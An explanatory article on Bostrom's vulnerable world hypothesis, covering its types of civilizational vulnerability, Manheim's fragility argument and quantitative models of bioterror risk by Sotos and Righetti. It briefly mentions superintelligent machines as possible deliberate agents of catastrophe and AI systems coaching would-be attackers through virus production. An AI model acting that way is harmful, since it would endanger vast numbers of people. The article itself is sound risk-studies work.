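# The vulnerable world hypothesis and its types of civilizational vulnerability

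## What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if people keep inventing, they will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, named the hypothesis and stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. Others had the same worry before him, but the physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no earlier in-depth analysis.

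### The urn of invention

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. So if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually pull it out.

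The words "that invents it" narrow the idea a good deal. European ships and weapons were ruinous for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, and Bostrom is willing to call that a black-ball event for them, but they hadn't invented those technologies. As far as Bostrom can tell, no whole civilization has yet destroyed itself with its own technology. The nearest cases are local. On one well-known account, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

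Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude. In the simple version, the color of every ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea of what they will find. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that correlate loosely with their colors, and tying some of them together with elastic so that pulling on one drags out its neighbors. The urn should also be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others (no society uses both jet planes and flint axes), and many people should be reaching into it at once. These changes give people some influence over which balls come out first, which partly answers the objection that the urn makes technological development look predetermined.

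### Easy nukes

Bostrom uses a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons to show what a black ball could be like. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

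In this version, Szilard first considers secrecy (the real Szilard also tried to stop his colleagues from publishing). But few physicists will agree to keep quiet unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student could work out the secret independently.

In the thought experiment, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. Roosevelt somehow gets nuclear physics banned outside guarded government laboratories, even though he cannot tell the public why. Physics departments close. The physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what the danger might be, and a few of them guess correctly. One tells a friend to impress him. Another thinks the ban is foolish and publishes. Disgruntled laboratory staff leak information, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists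 in other countries discover it independently.

There is a general reason why secrecy fails here, and it is a matter of arithmetic. Where many people can each release a secret on their own, the chance that at least one of them does so climbs towards certainty as their number grows. Take 300 physicists who know, and give each an independent 1 per cent chance of letting it out. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. (The 300 and the 1 per cent are only for illustration.)

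Before the first attack, banning the ingredients would be no easier politically than closing the physics departments. After nuclear explosions in a few cities, governments would probably have the will, but metal is too widespread for them to get rid of it. They could outlaw glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but shards would lie about the landscape for years. They could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would have hidden theirs beforehand. Enough of the material would reach nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what happens that many cities would be destroyed.

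Bostrom sketches two outcomes. In the better one, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, with paid informers, police raids on private homes and perhaps execution on the spot for anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the worse one, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, until society is too reduced for anyone to build a bomb. Even then the danger would return, because survivors would remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover it once they took up nuclear physics again.

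Physicists now know that the premise is false, but it was not absurd beforehand. Nielsen points out that the energy in a nuclear weapon accounts for little of its cost. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The main barrier was the difficulty of producing fissile material, and nobody in 1933 could have known how difficult that would be. Expert intuition was not much help either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, was sure that the atomic bomb would "never go off". This history shows that people can be badly wrong about whether there is an easy route to mass destruction until they understand the physics, but it is not evidence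 that such a route exists.

### The statement, and the world it describes

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if "technological development continues", "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that would make civilizational devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The phrase "a set of capabilities" is broader than the urn metaphor suggests, since several inventions that are harmless individually might be ruinous together. Bostrom doesn't specify when the capabilities would be attained or what probability counts as "extremely likely".

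The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, or more exactly for three features of it.

The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping illegal acts before they happen. States can punish many crimes, but they cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit one, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every well-run state tries to prevent murder, for example, but murders still happen.

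The second is a limited capacity for global governance, meaning that states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them when their vital security interests are at stake. They did manage to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have not managed to get rid of nuclear weapons. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe say the remedy could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state, or a very robust system of cooperation among many states. They take no position on which would be best.

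The third feature is the diversity of human motives. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few do most of the damage in "easy nukes", but Bostrom's four types of vulnerability also include ones that arise from the ordinary self-interest of everybody else or from bad luck.

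Students of international relations already use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term covers both that absence and the inability of even a capable state to control everyone inside its borders. He treats both as matters of degree, so he calls the condition only "semi-anarchic" and writes of exiting it "sufficiently". Nielsen finds the definition interesting but a little awkward, because two of its three parts describe a civilization by what it lacks, and because words like "governance" may have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans. This is a much greater difficulty for applying the hypothesis to civilizations on other planets than for applying it on Earth.

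### How bad is devastation?

Bostrom's threshold is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put the population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of about $126 trillion this year, so to meet the GDP threshold, annual output would have to fall by more than about $63 trillion and stay that low for more than a decade.

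No twentieth-century disaster came close to this threshold. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the share that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. According to the IMF, it shrank by 2.7 per cent in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and grew by 6.7 per cent in 2021.

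These are still far from extinction. Bostrom chose them because he wants to know when the harm from leaving the world order as it is would outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically. Even without the threat of human extinction, a person who distrusts government surveillance might accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

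A stricter version, for those who care chiefly about extinction, is that at some level of technology an *existential catastrophe* occurs by default, meaning that intelligent life originating on Earth dies out or permanently loses its potential for a valuable future. If the stricter version is true, so is the ordinary one, but the reverse does not hold. A pandemic that killed two billion people, and from which the rest recovered, would count as devastation but not as existential catastrophe. An argument against the ordinary hypothesis therefore has to show more than that humanity would survive some weapon or disease. It has to show that fewer than about 1.2 billion people would die and that the economy would not collapse for a decade.

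### What counts as technology, and when a vulnerability ends

Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense he can, to include machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, ways of organizing people, ideologies and memes. A new method of running a criminal enterprise could in principle be a black ball. Natural dangers such as an approaching meteor do not count, though better technology might help against them. The drawback of this breadth is that it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a black ball could come from more places. It also makes a halt to "technological development" nearly unthinkable, because that would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere.

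A vulnerability *opens* when the dangerous capability arrives. In "easy nukes", this happens when somebody discovers the trick with the glass. It *closes* when some protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can produce them. Regress might not be enough, because stockpiled weapons could outlast the ability to make new ones. If no protection is possible and no regress occurs, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

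*Stabilizing* a vulnerability, as opposed to closing it, means changing the default condition enough that the dangerous capability, though still there, does not lead to catastrophe. If anyone with basic training could make a lethal virus, for example, a cheap and fully effective vaccine would close the vulnerability. Constant monitoring of everyone able to make the virus might stabilize it, but would have to continue for as long as the vulnerability stayed open.

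### A conditional claim

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely if technological development continues and the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. The prediction no longer follows if either condition is removed, so Bostrom argues that the hypothesis, if true, would be bad news but would not mean that civilization is doomed. He lists four possible ways out. Restricting technological development would remove the first condition. The other three would each undo one feature of the default condition, by narrowing the range of human motives, making preventive policing extremely effective, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom expects only limited help from restricting technology or narrowing motives. A person can accept the hypothesis and still reject all four remedies as worse than the risk, and Bostrom says he has not settled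 whether more surveillance or stronger global governance would be desirable on balance.

Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. He and van der Merwe took the same position in 2021. This position is compatible with anything from mild doubt to firm belief.

Nielsen approves of this move because a question can be worth asking before anyone knows the answer. He also proposes a contrasting Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the default condition persists. He means it as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, not a strict negation, so there is a continuum of positions between them. Someone who puts the chance of reaching such capabilities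 at 30 per cent, for example, holds neither view. Both hypotheses can also be true, because Nielsen writes of civilization being "extinguished" while Bostrom's threshold is far lower. Both would hold if the worst reachable technology would almost certainly kill two billion people but could never kill everyone.

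## How to tell which type of vulnerability a technology presents

In "easy nukes", a few hundred murderous people could bring down civilization. Other black balls could do so through the ordinary fears of governments, the everyday habits of billions of people, or an accident in a well-run laboratory. Bostrom sorts these possibilities into four types of vulnerability, mainly by what motives people would need to do the damage and how much damage each person could do, so a reader can classify most cases by asking three questions in order.

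1. Would devastation follow even if nobody wanted it and no rivalry or private gain pushed anyone into running the risk? If so, the vulnerability is Type-0.
2. If not, would only people with very unusual motives do the damage? If so, it is Type-1.
3. If ordinary motives are enough, could one actor devastate civilization alone? If so, it is Type-2a. If it would take a great many actors, each doing slight harm, it is Type-2b.

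| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that its discovery leads by default to accidental devastation | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter |
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
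| Type-2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

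Bostrom classes an unintended disaster as Type-0 only if it came from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. In a Type-0 case, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they could have reached agreement with everyone else, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If a government instead tests a bomb that it knows might ignite the atmosphere, because it fears that an enemy will build one first, the rivalry makes this Type-2a, even though nobody wants the fire.

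The second question is what share of the people who could do the damage would do it. Very few people would destroy a city if they would suffer greatly for it. Suppose the share is one in a million. If only nine actors had the means, the same as the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance that any would do it is about 9 in a million. If 100 million people had the means, about 100 would do it. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore depends on the means spreading widely. In Type-2 cases, most normal people in the same position would be tempted. A government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, and a commuter has a reason to drive to work. When the temptation is to launch a nuclear strike, it is alarming if even a few actors are able to.

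The question about motives has to come before the question about numbers. The "easy nukes" scenario is Type-1 because each bomber does enormous harm, hardly anyone else with the same materials would do it, and the bombers don't need to coordinate. Someone who started by counting bombers might wrongly choose Type-2b, because one bomb ruins one city and devastating civilization might take hundreds of bombers.

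### Why the type matters

Each type exposes a different weakness in the world order. In a Type-1 case, the weakness is inside states, which cannot stop every determined person. The threat of punishment does not deter people who will accept any consequence, so the main remedy is preventive policing.

A Type-2a vulnerability calls for global governance. Preventive policing does little about it, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens can still launch a first strike. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

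"Worse global warming" also mainly requires global governance. Dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. The hard part would be getting enough states to adopt the rules.

Type-0 is the only one of the four types that Bostrom defines without referring to the semi-anarchic default condition. Even a united and perfectly policed world could run the fatal experiment. More caution might prevent it, but only if less cautious people did not then get hold of the same technology, which coordination could help prevent.

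Different types of vulnerability can need the same remedy. If one person could kill billions with a homemade pathogen, which is a Type-1 vulnerability, every state would have to police its own population. One state's refusal would endanger everyone, so global governance would be needed too. Some Type-2b vulnerabilities would also need intensive policing. Bostrom's example is a "runaway mob" that kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. Each person is safer joining, so the mob keeps growing, and fining its members afterwards would not stop it.

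### Hard cases

The same technology can fall under several types. Nuclear weapons would be Type-1 if anyone could make them and Type-2a if a first strike were safe. Bostrom worries mainly that biotechnology might let lone attackers cause mass death, but he also lists biological weapons, drone swarms and artificial intelligence as possible sources of a future Type-2a vulnerability. It therefore makes more sense to classify scenarios than technologies, where a scenario includes who has the technology and what they would gain from using it. A measure that deals with one scenario may do nothing about another. For example, guarding a laboratory against thieves does not stop the government that owns it from using what is inside.

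The type can also change as a technology gets cheaper. The difficulty and cost of enriching uranium are a large part of why only states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation for enriching uranium, because any way to make weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens that barrier. If the cost fell far enough, individuals would become a danger as well as states. Some black balls might change similarly within a few years of their discovery. At first, only specialists in one type of laboratory might be able to use them, and screening the staff could make a real difference, but it would no longer do so once an average person could do the same thing at home.

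Factors other than cost can also change how dangerous a technology is. Nielsen came to think that whether an easy recipe for ruin exists depends on more than the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology, which he had at first thought settled the question. For instance, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it, so the same pathogen could be a Type-1 vulnerability in one century and cause only minor illness in another.

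Motives also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel can't show how large the effect is, but the more general point is sound. If the residual grows, a technology that was not quite a Type-1 vulnerability can become one even if the technology stays the same.

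Bostrom remarks in a note that Type-0 could be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned people. "Easy nukes" might require hundreds of them, a doomsday pathogen one, and "surprising strangelets" none. In practice, the step from one to zero differs from the others because the police no longer have an ill-intentioned person to look for.

The border between Type-0 and Type-2a is blurred too. Even the strangelets example may involve some failure of coordination, because the officials who fund physics may care more about satisfying curiosity and less about safety than taxpayers do, and because countries compete for scientific prestige.

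Another awkward case lies between Type-2a and Type-2b. Bostrom imagines a group of governments that each kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. None reaches the threshold for civilizational devastation alone, but together they do. He counts this as a special case of Type-2a, so the third question is better read as whether the damage comes from a few powerful actors or from a great many insignificant ones.

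### Is the list complete?

A dictator with a large nuclear arsenal might want to destroy civilization for its own sake. This danger seems to fall between the types. It isn't Type-1, because the weapons are not easy to get, and it isn't Type-2a, because ordinary incentives do not favor the act. Bostrom's typology leaves it out because the hypothesis is about "black balls", technologies that make devastation extremely likely, and a handful of rulers at any one time will probably not include such a person. The danger is still real, and it adds up over many decades and many rulers.

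The typology may also miss disasters that begin undramatically. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that focusing on explosive catastrophes that could directly kill everyone at once is unhelpful. Ćirković gives the example of advances in neurotechnology that distort public debate worldwide. Bostrom's definitions can include slow disasters, since they set no time limit and Type-2b damage is gradual by nature. But distorted debate would count only if it eventually led to deaths or economic losses large enough to meet his threshold.

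David Manheim makes the most developed proposal for an addition. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), he argues that white and gray balls could be enough to destroy civilization. People keep adopting technologies that make production more efficient, and these technologies increasingly depend on one another. Manheim hypothesizes that if this continues indefinitely, "systemic fragility will increase" until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

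He starts from a simple model. Suppose a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ in a given year. The chance that the whole system fails that year is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N).

An old family farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the farm had about a 3 per cent chance of failing. A modern farm may rely on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and much else. With 100 essential components, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the farm's chance would be about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent and the 100 are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out real farms' spare parts and alternative suppliers. It therefore shows how risk grows as a farm depends on more components, but does not predict how often farms will fail.

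Many farms failing at different times would not bring down civilization either. Manheim says collapse on that scale requires three further conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, for instance because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who knew the old methods have retired. Failures must spread from one system to the next or hit many systems at once through a shared weak point. Failures must also be rare enough that people build far beyond what they could maintain or replace before anything goes badly wrong.

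In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim explains that small breakdowns lead people to look for weaknesses and pay for repairs. Where small breakdowns are rare, complexity can build up without this scrutiny, so the eventual failure is much larger. He calls this a "complexity overhang".

There is good evidence that industries share weak points without knowing it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had already tried to reduce their supply chain risks discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down. But this caused a shortage of metallic paint, and doesn't show that a shared weak point could lead to the death of 1.2 billion people.

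The claim that collapse is inevitable is much weaker. Manheim himself lists three assumptions that it needs:

- At least one critical system, such as agriculture, goes on trading resilience for efficiency.
- Resources never become so abundant that resilience is easy to afford.
- Fragility remains hard to detect.

If any of them is false, the hypothesis fails. He also mentions an exception to the trend, distributed computing that keeps working when parts fail, which arguably improves both efficiency and robustness.

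Greater interdependence can also be protective. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade can make up for a local harvest failure but can also spread a large disruption around the world. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that growing interconnection, shrinking diversity and dependence on technology make global catastrophe more likely and potentially more severe. That is a good reason to worry about fragility, but it is far from showing that catastrophe is nearly certain.

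Much of Manheim's argument about fragility describes a Type-2b vulnerability, although he calls fragility a "fifth possibility" beyond Bostrom's four. A company can lose only what it has, even if its failure would ruin many others, so it spends less on backups than would be best for society. Manheim compares this to pollution in Bostrom's climate example. Many actors follow ordinary incentives, and the slight harm each does adds up. Fragility doesn't come from a single black ball, but it can still be Type-2b because Bostrom defines that type by "some level of technology", not by one invention. The remedies are also similar, since Manheim expects global governance, but not preventive policing, to help.

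This does not cover fragility that nobody could see. Bostrom's test for Type-0 helps classify a collapse of that kind. The collapse is Type-2b if companies and governments would have paid for the backups had they been able to make binding agreements. If they would still have overlooked the weakness, it is closer to Type-0, though Bostrom's definition would have to cover a combination of many technologies, not just a single one.

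Fragility is therefore better understood as a way Type-2b or Type-0 vulnerabilities can arise than as a fifth type. It still matters when looking for vulnerabilities in advance, because inspecting inventions one at a time would miss it. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that promote resilience and considering how each new technology would affect the systems that come to depend on it.

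## Type-1: testing whether a few people could devastate civilization

Greater destructive power can make up for less ease of use in creating a Type-1 vulnerability, and vice versa, so a technology does not have to be extreme in both. Bostrom illustrates this with three imaginary weapons. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would definitely be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall just short, since most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year to make a germ that can kill billions after a single release. He expects civilization would then last only a few years, because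 only one team has to succeed.

Attackers would have to kill about 1.2 billion people to reach Bostrom's threshold by deaths alone, so the more people each attack kills, the fewer attackers it takes.

| Average deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Share of humanity, at one attacker each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 123 | 1 in 67 million |
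| 100 million | 13 | 1 in 630 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4.1 billion |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide. If each of them carried out one attack, each attack would have to kill an average of about 150,000 people to reach the threshold. A hydrogen bomb in a large city could do that, so "very easy nukes" passes this test.

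However, not all of the 8,200 willing people would succeed. Some would be too young or too ill, some would never learn the method, and several might choose the same city. The need for a team reduces the number further, since 8,200 people could form at most 1,640 teams of five and would first have to find each other without alerting the police. On the other hand, the table leaves out deaths from famine and the breakdown of trade, and a deep enough economic collapse lasting more than a decade would meet Bostrom's threshold by itself.

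### How long civilization would last

"Bio-doom" is the easiest case to model because one success is enough to end a civilization. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) calculates how long a civilization could expect to survive under that condition. Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, but he also applied the model to Earth.

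The model has two parameters. E is the number of "entities" (people, groups or governments) that have the means to end civilization. P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Each entity therefore has a probability of 1 − P of getting through a year without doing it. If the entities act independently, the probability that civilization survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

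The median lifetime is the value of y at which this probability has fallen to one half, which is ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very nearly −P, so

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

If P is one in a million, the median lifetime of a civilization is about 231 years when E, the number of people able to end it, is 3,000, and about 3.9 years when E is 180,000. Growth in E shortens these times. If E started at 3,000 and grew by 2 per cent a year, the median would be about 86 years.

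The figure of 180,000 comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Sotos searched it for papers from 2008 to 2015 under the heading "genetic techniques" and found 585,004, with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of these names appeared on five or more papers. He uses these authors as a stand-in for the people who could quickly exploit some future discovery, and does not suggest that they could end civilization now. He puts the present value of E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control nuclear arsenals.

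Sotos also gives a milder example for the near future, in which E is 10,000 and P is one in ten million. The median lifetime is then almost 700 years, but the risk reaches 1 per cent after only 10 years. This worries him because new treatments for infections take so long to arrive.

### Testing the assumptions

Sotos assumes the weapon never fails. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, civilization's median lifetime when 3,000 people have the weapon (E = 3,000) would rise from 231 years to about 23,000. E should therefore include only people who could complete every step of an attack, and having written five genetics papers is weak evidence that someone could.

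He also assumes that people act independently, whereas real attackers often imitate each other. Where one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization, imitation makes survival more likely for a given average number of attacks, because the attacks come in clusters with longer quiet periods between them. In "easy nukes", where devastation takes hundreds of attacks, imitation makes it more likely. Bostrom expects that after the first attack there, the idea would occur to people everywhere.

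Sotos keeps P constant and admits that it would vary in a real civilization. A bigger problem is that nobody knows even roughly what P is. Suppose 180,000 people have the means, and P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. Civilization is almost certain to end within a century if P is one in a million, and has a 98 per cent chance of surviving if P is one in a billion, so its overall chance of survival is about 49 per cent. Putting the average of the two values into the formula would wrongly give a chance of about 1 in 8,000. A median lifetime of a few years is therefore alarming only if we are confident of the value of P used to calculate it.

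Defences lower E, and a good enough defence could bring it to zero, because a person whose attack would be stopped does not have the means to end civilization. Sotos doubts that defences would keep up with new attacks. Each new disease might need its own remedy, and health authorities would have to detect the outbreak, develop the remedy and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization could be exposed for a million years. A single defence that worked against all of them would end the danger, but Sotos calls such a technology "currently indistinguishable from magic".

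Finally, the model is about the end of civilization, and Bostrom's threshold is lower. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper that shows how much this matters. In it, each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills, on average, half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before its numbers fall below 4,000. But at those rates, there would initially be about 1,000 attacks a year, and the first would probably exceed Bostrom's threshold.

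### Who would do it?

Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. In 1995, Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening up to 5,000.

Neither group clearly wanted to kill everyone. Torres (2016) notes in *Agential Risks* that Aum expected its own members to survive the coming world war, and that al-Qaeda wants to change humanity, not destroy it. Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen of Earth had one. A person who wants human extinction must be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. Torres knows of no notable group that has combined the two. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997, for instance, did not try to kill the rest of humanity.

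Torres lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic actors" with personal motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Idiosyncratic actors are arguably the most numerous. Torres's main example is the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres believes they would have caused an existential catastrophe if they could have done it by pressing a button. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because they never had that power.

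The vulnerable world hypothesis requires less destruction than the doomsday button would cause. A cult that wants to kill most outsiders and rule the survivors would fail Torres's test for extinction but could easily kill 15 per cent of humanity. Torres also thinks many more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose. Sotos includes accidents in P, so P does not measure the apocalyptic residual alone.

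In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, estimates that about 89,000 people today could make a dangerous virus without being stopped. He estimates that about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. On these figures, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths is about 0.15 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent if AI systems became good enough to coach people through the work.

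The estimates of motive are the least reliable part. Righetti counts about two plotters in 30 years who had science degrees and might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million a year. He also considers the rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate their presidents, about 0.1 per million a year. Forecasters he surveyed gave estimates from less than 0.01 to 100 per million.

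He has several reasons to think that the public record understates the danger. Police may keep foiled plots quiet. Only about eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a quiet period may not last. On the other hand, al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

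Even the lowest of Righetti's three rates would be enough to devastate civilization if everyone had the means. At 0.01 attempts per million people a year, a world of 8.2 billion people would produce 82 attempts annually. In "moderately easy bio-doom", one success would be enough. If each attempt instead killed a million people, the total would reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths in about 15 years. A shortage of murderous people is therefore unlikely to protect civilization from a weapon like bio-doom. Civilization has been protected so far because nobody knows of a weapon that is both that easy and that deadly. The attack in Righetti's scenario is far less deadly, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it succeeds, about one five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.

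### How much it would help to shrink the residual

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reasoning depends on how little anyone knows about the next dangerous technology.

Let R be the number of people in the residual who have the means to attack, and N the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with a new technology. Civilization is devastated if N is no greater than R. Bostrom suggests a roughly log-uniform prior for N, which means that N is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

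The dangerous values of N run from 1 to R, and so cover k = log₁₀ R orders of magnitude. Halving the residual saves civilization only if N lies between R/2 and R. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, so

reduction in risk ≈ 0.3 ÷ k

The reduction in risk is 10 per cent if k is 3 and 5 per cent if k is 6. For a residual of 8,200 people, k is about 3.9 and the reduction is about 8 per cent. Halving the risk would require shrinking that residual to about 90 people.

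In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of dangerous people doubles the median lifetime. The two results are compatible because Bostrom calculates whether devastation happens at all, while Sotos calculates when. With 3,000 people and P at one in a million, halving the number cuts the chance of destruction within a century from 26 per cent to 14 per cent. With 180,000 people, destruction within a century remains almost certain, but the median lifetime rises from just under four years to just under eight, a delay that would matter if a vaccine were on the way.

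Ćirković makes a similar argument about buying time, based on his "Ye Wenjie effect". He argues that some people embrace totalitarianism's contempt for life, while others become so disillusioned with the world that they lose their empathy. He therefore wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and deradicalize people those movements have already affected. He also warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to catch attackers gradually becomes totalitarian and so creates more of them.

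The known cases only partly support Ćirković. The Columbine killers and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to bring down industrial civilization, grew up in the democratic United States, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Ćirković could reply that he includes totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, which would cover al-Qaeda and perhaps Aum. But this makes the effect harder to test, and he doesn't estimate its size.

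### Are small groups becoming more lethal?

In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions the common belief that technology is steadily increasing the harm one person can do. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking.

Hanson quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality in 2018 and found that it had risen faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But lethality per dollar was about the same for nuclear weapons as for the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

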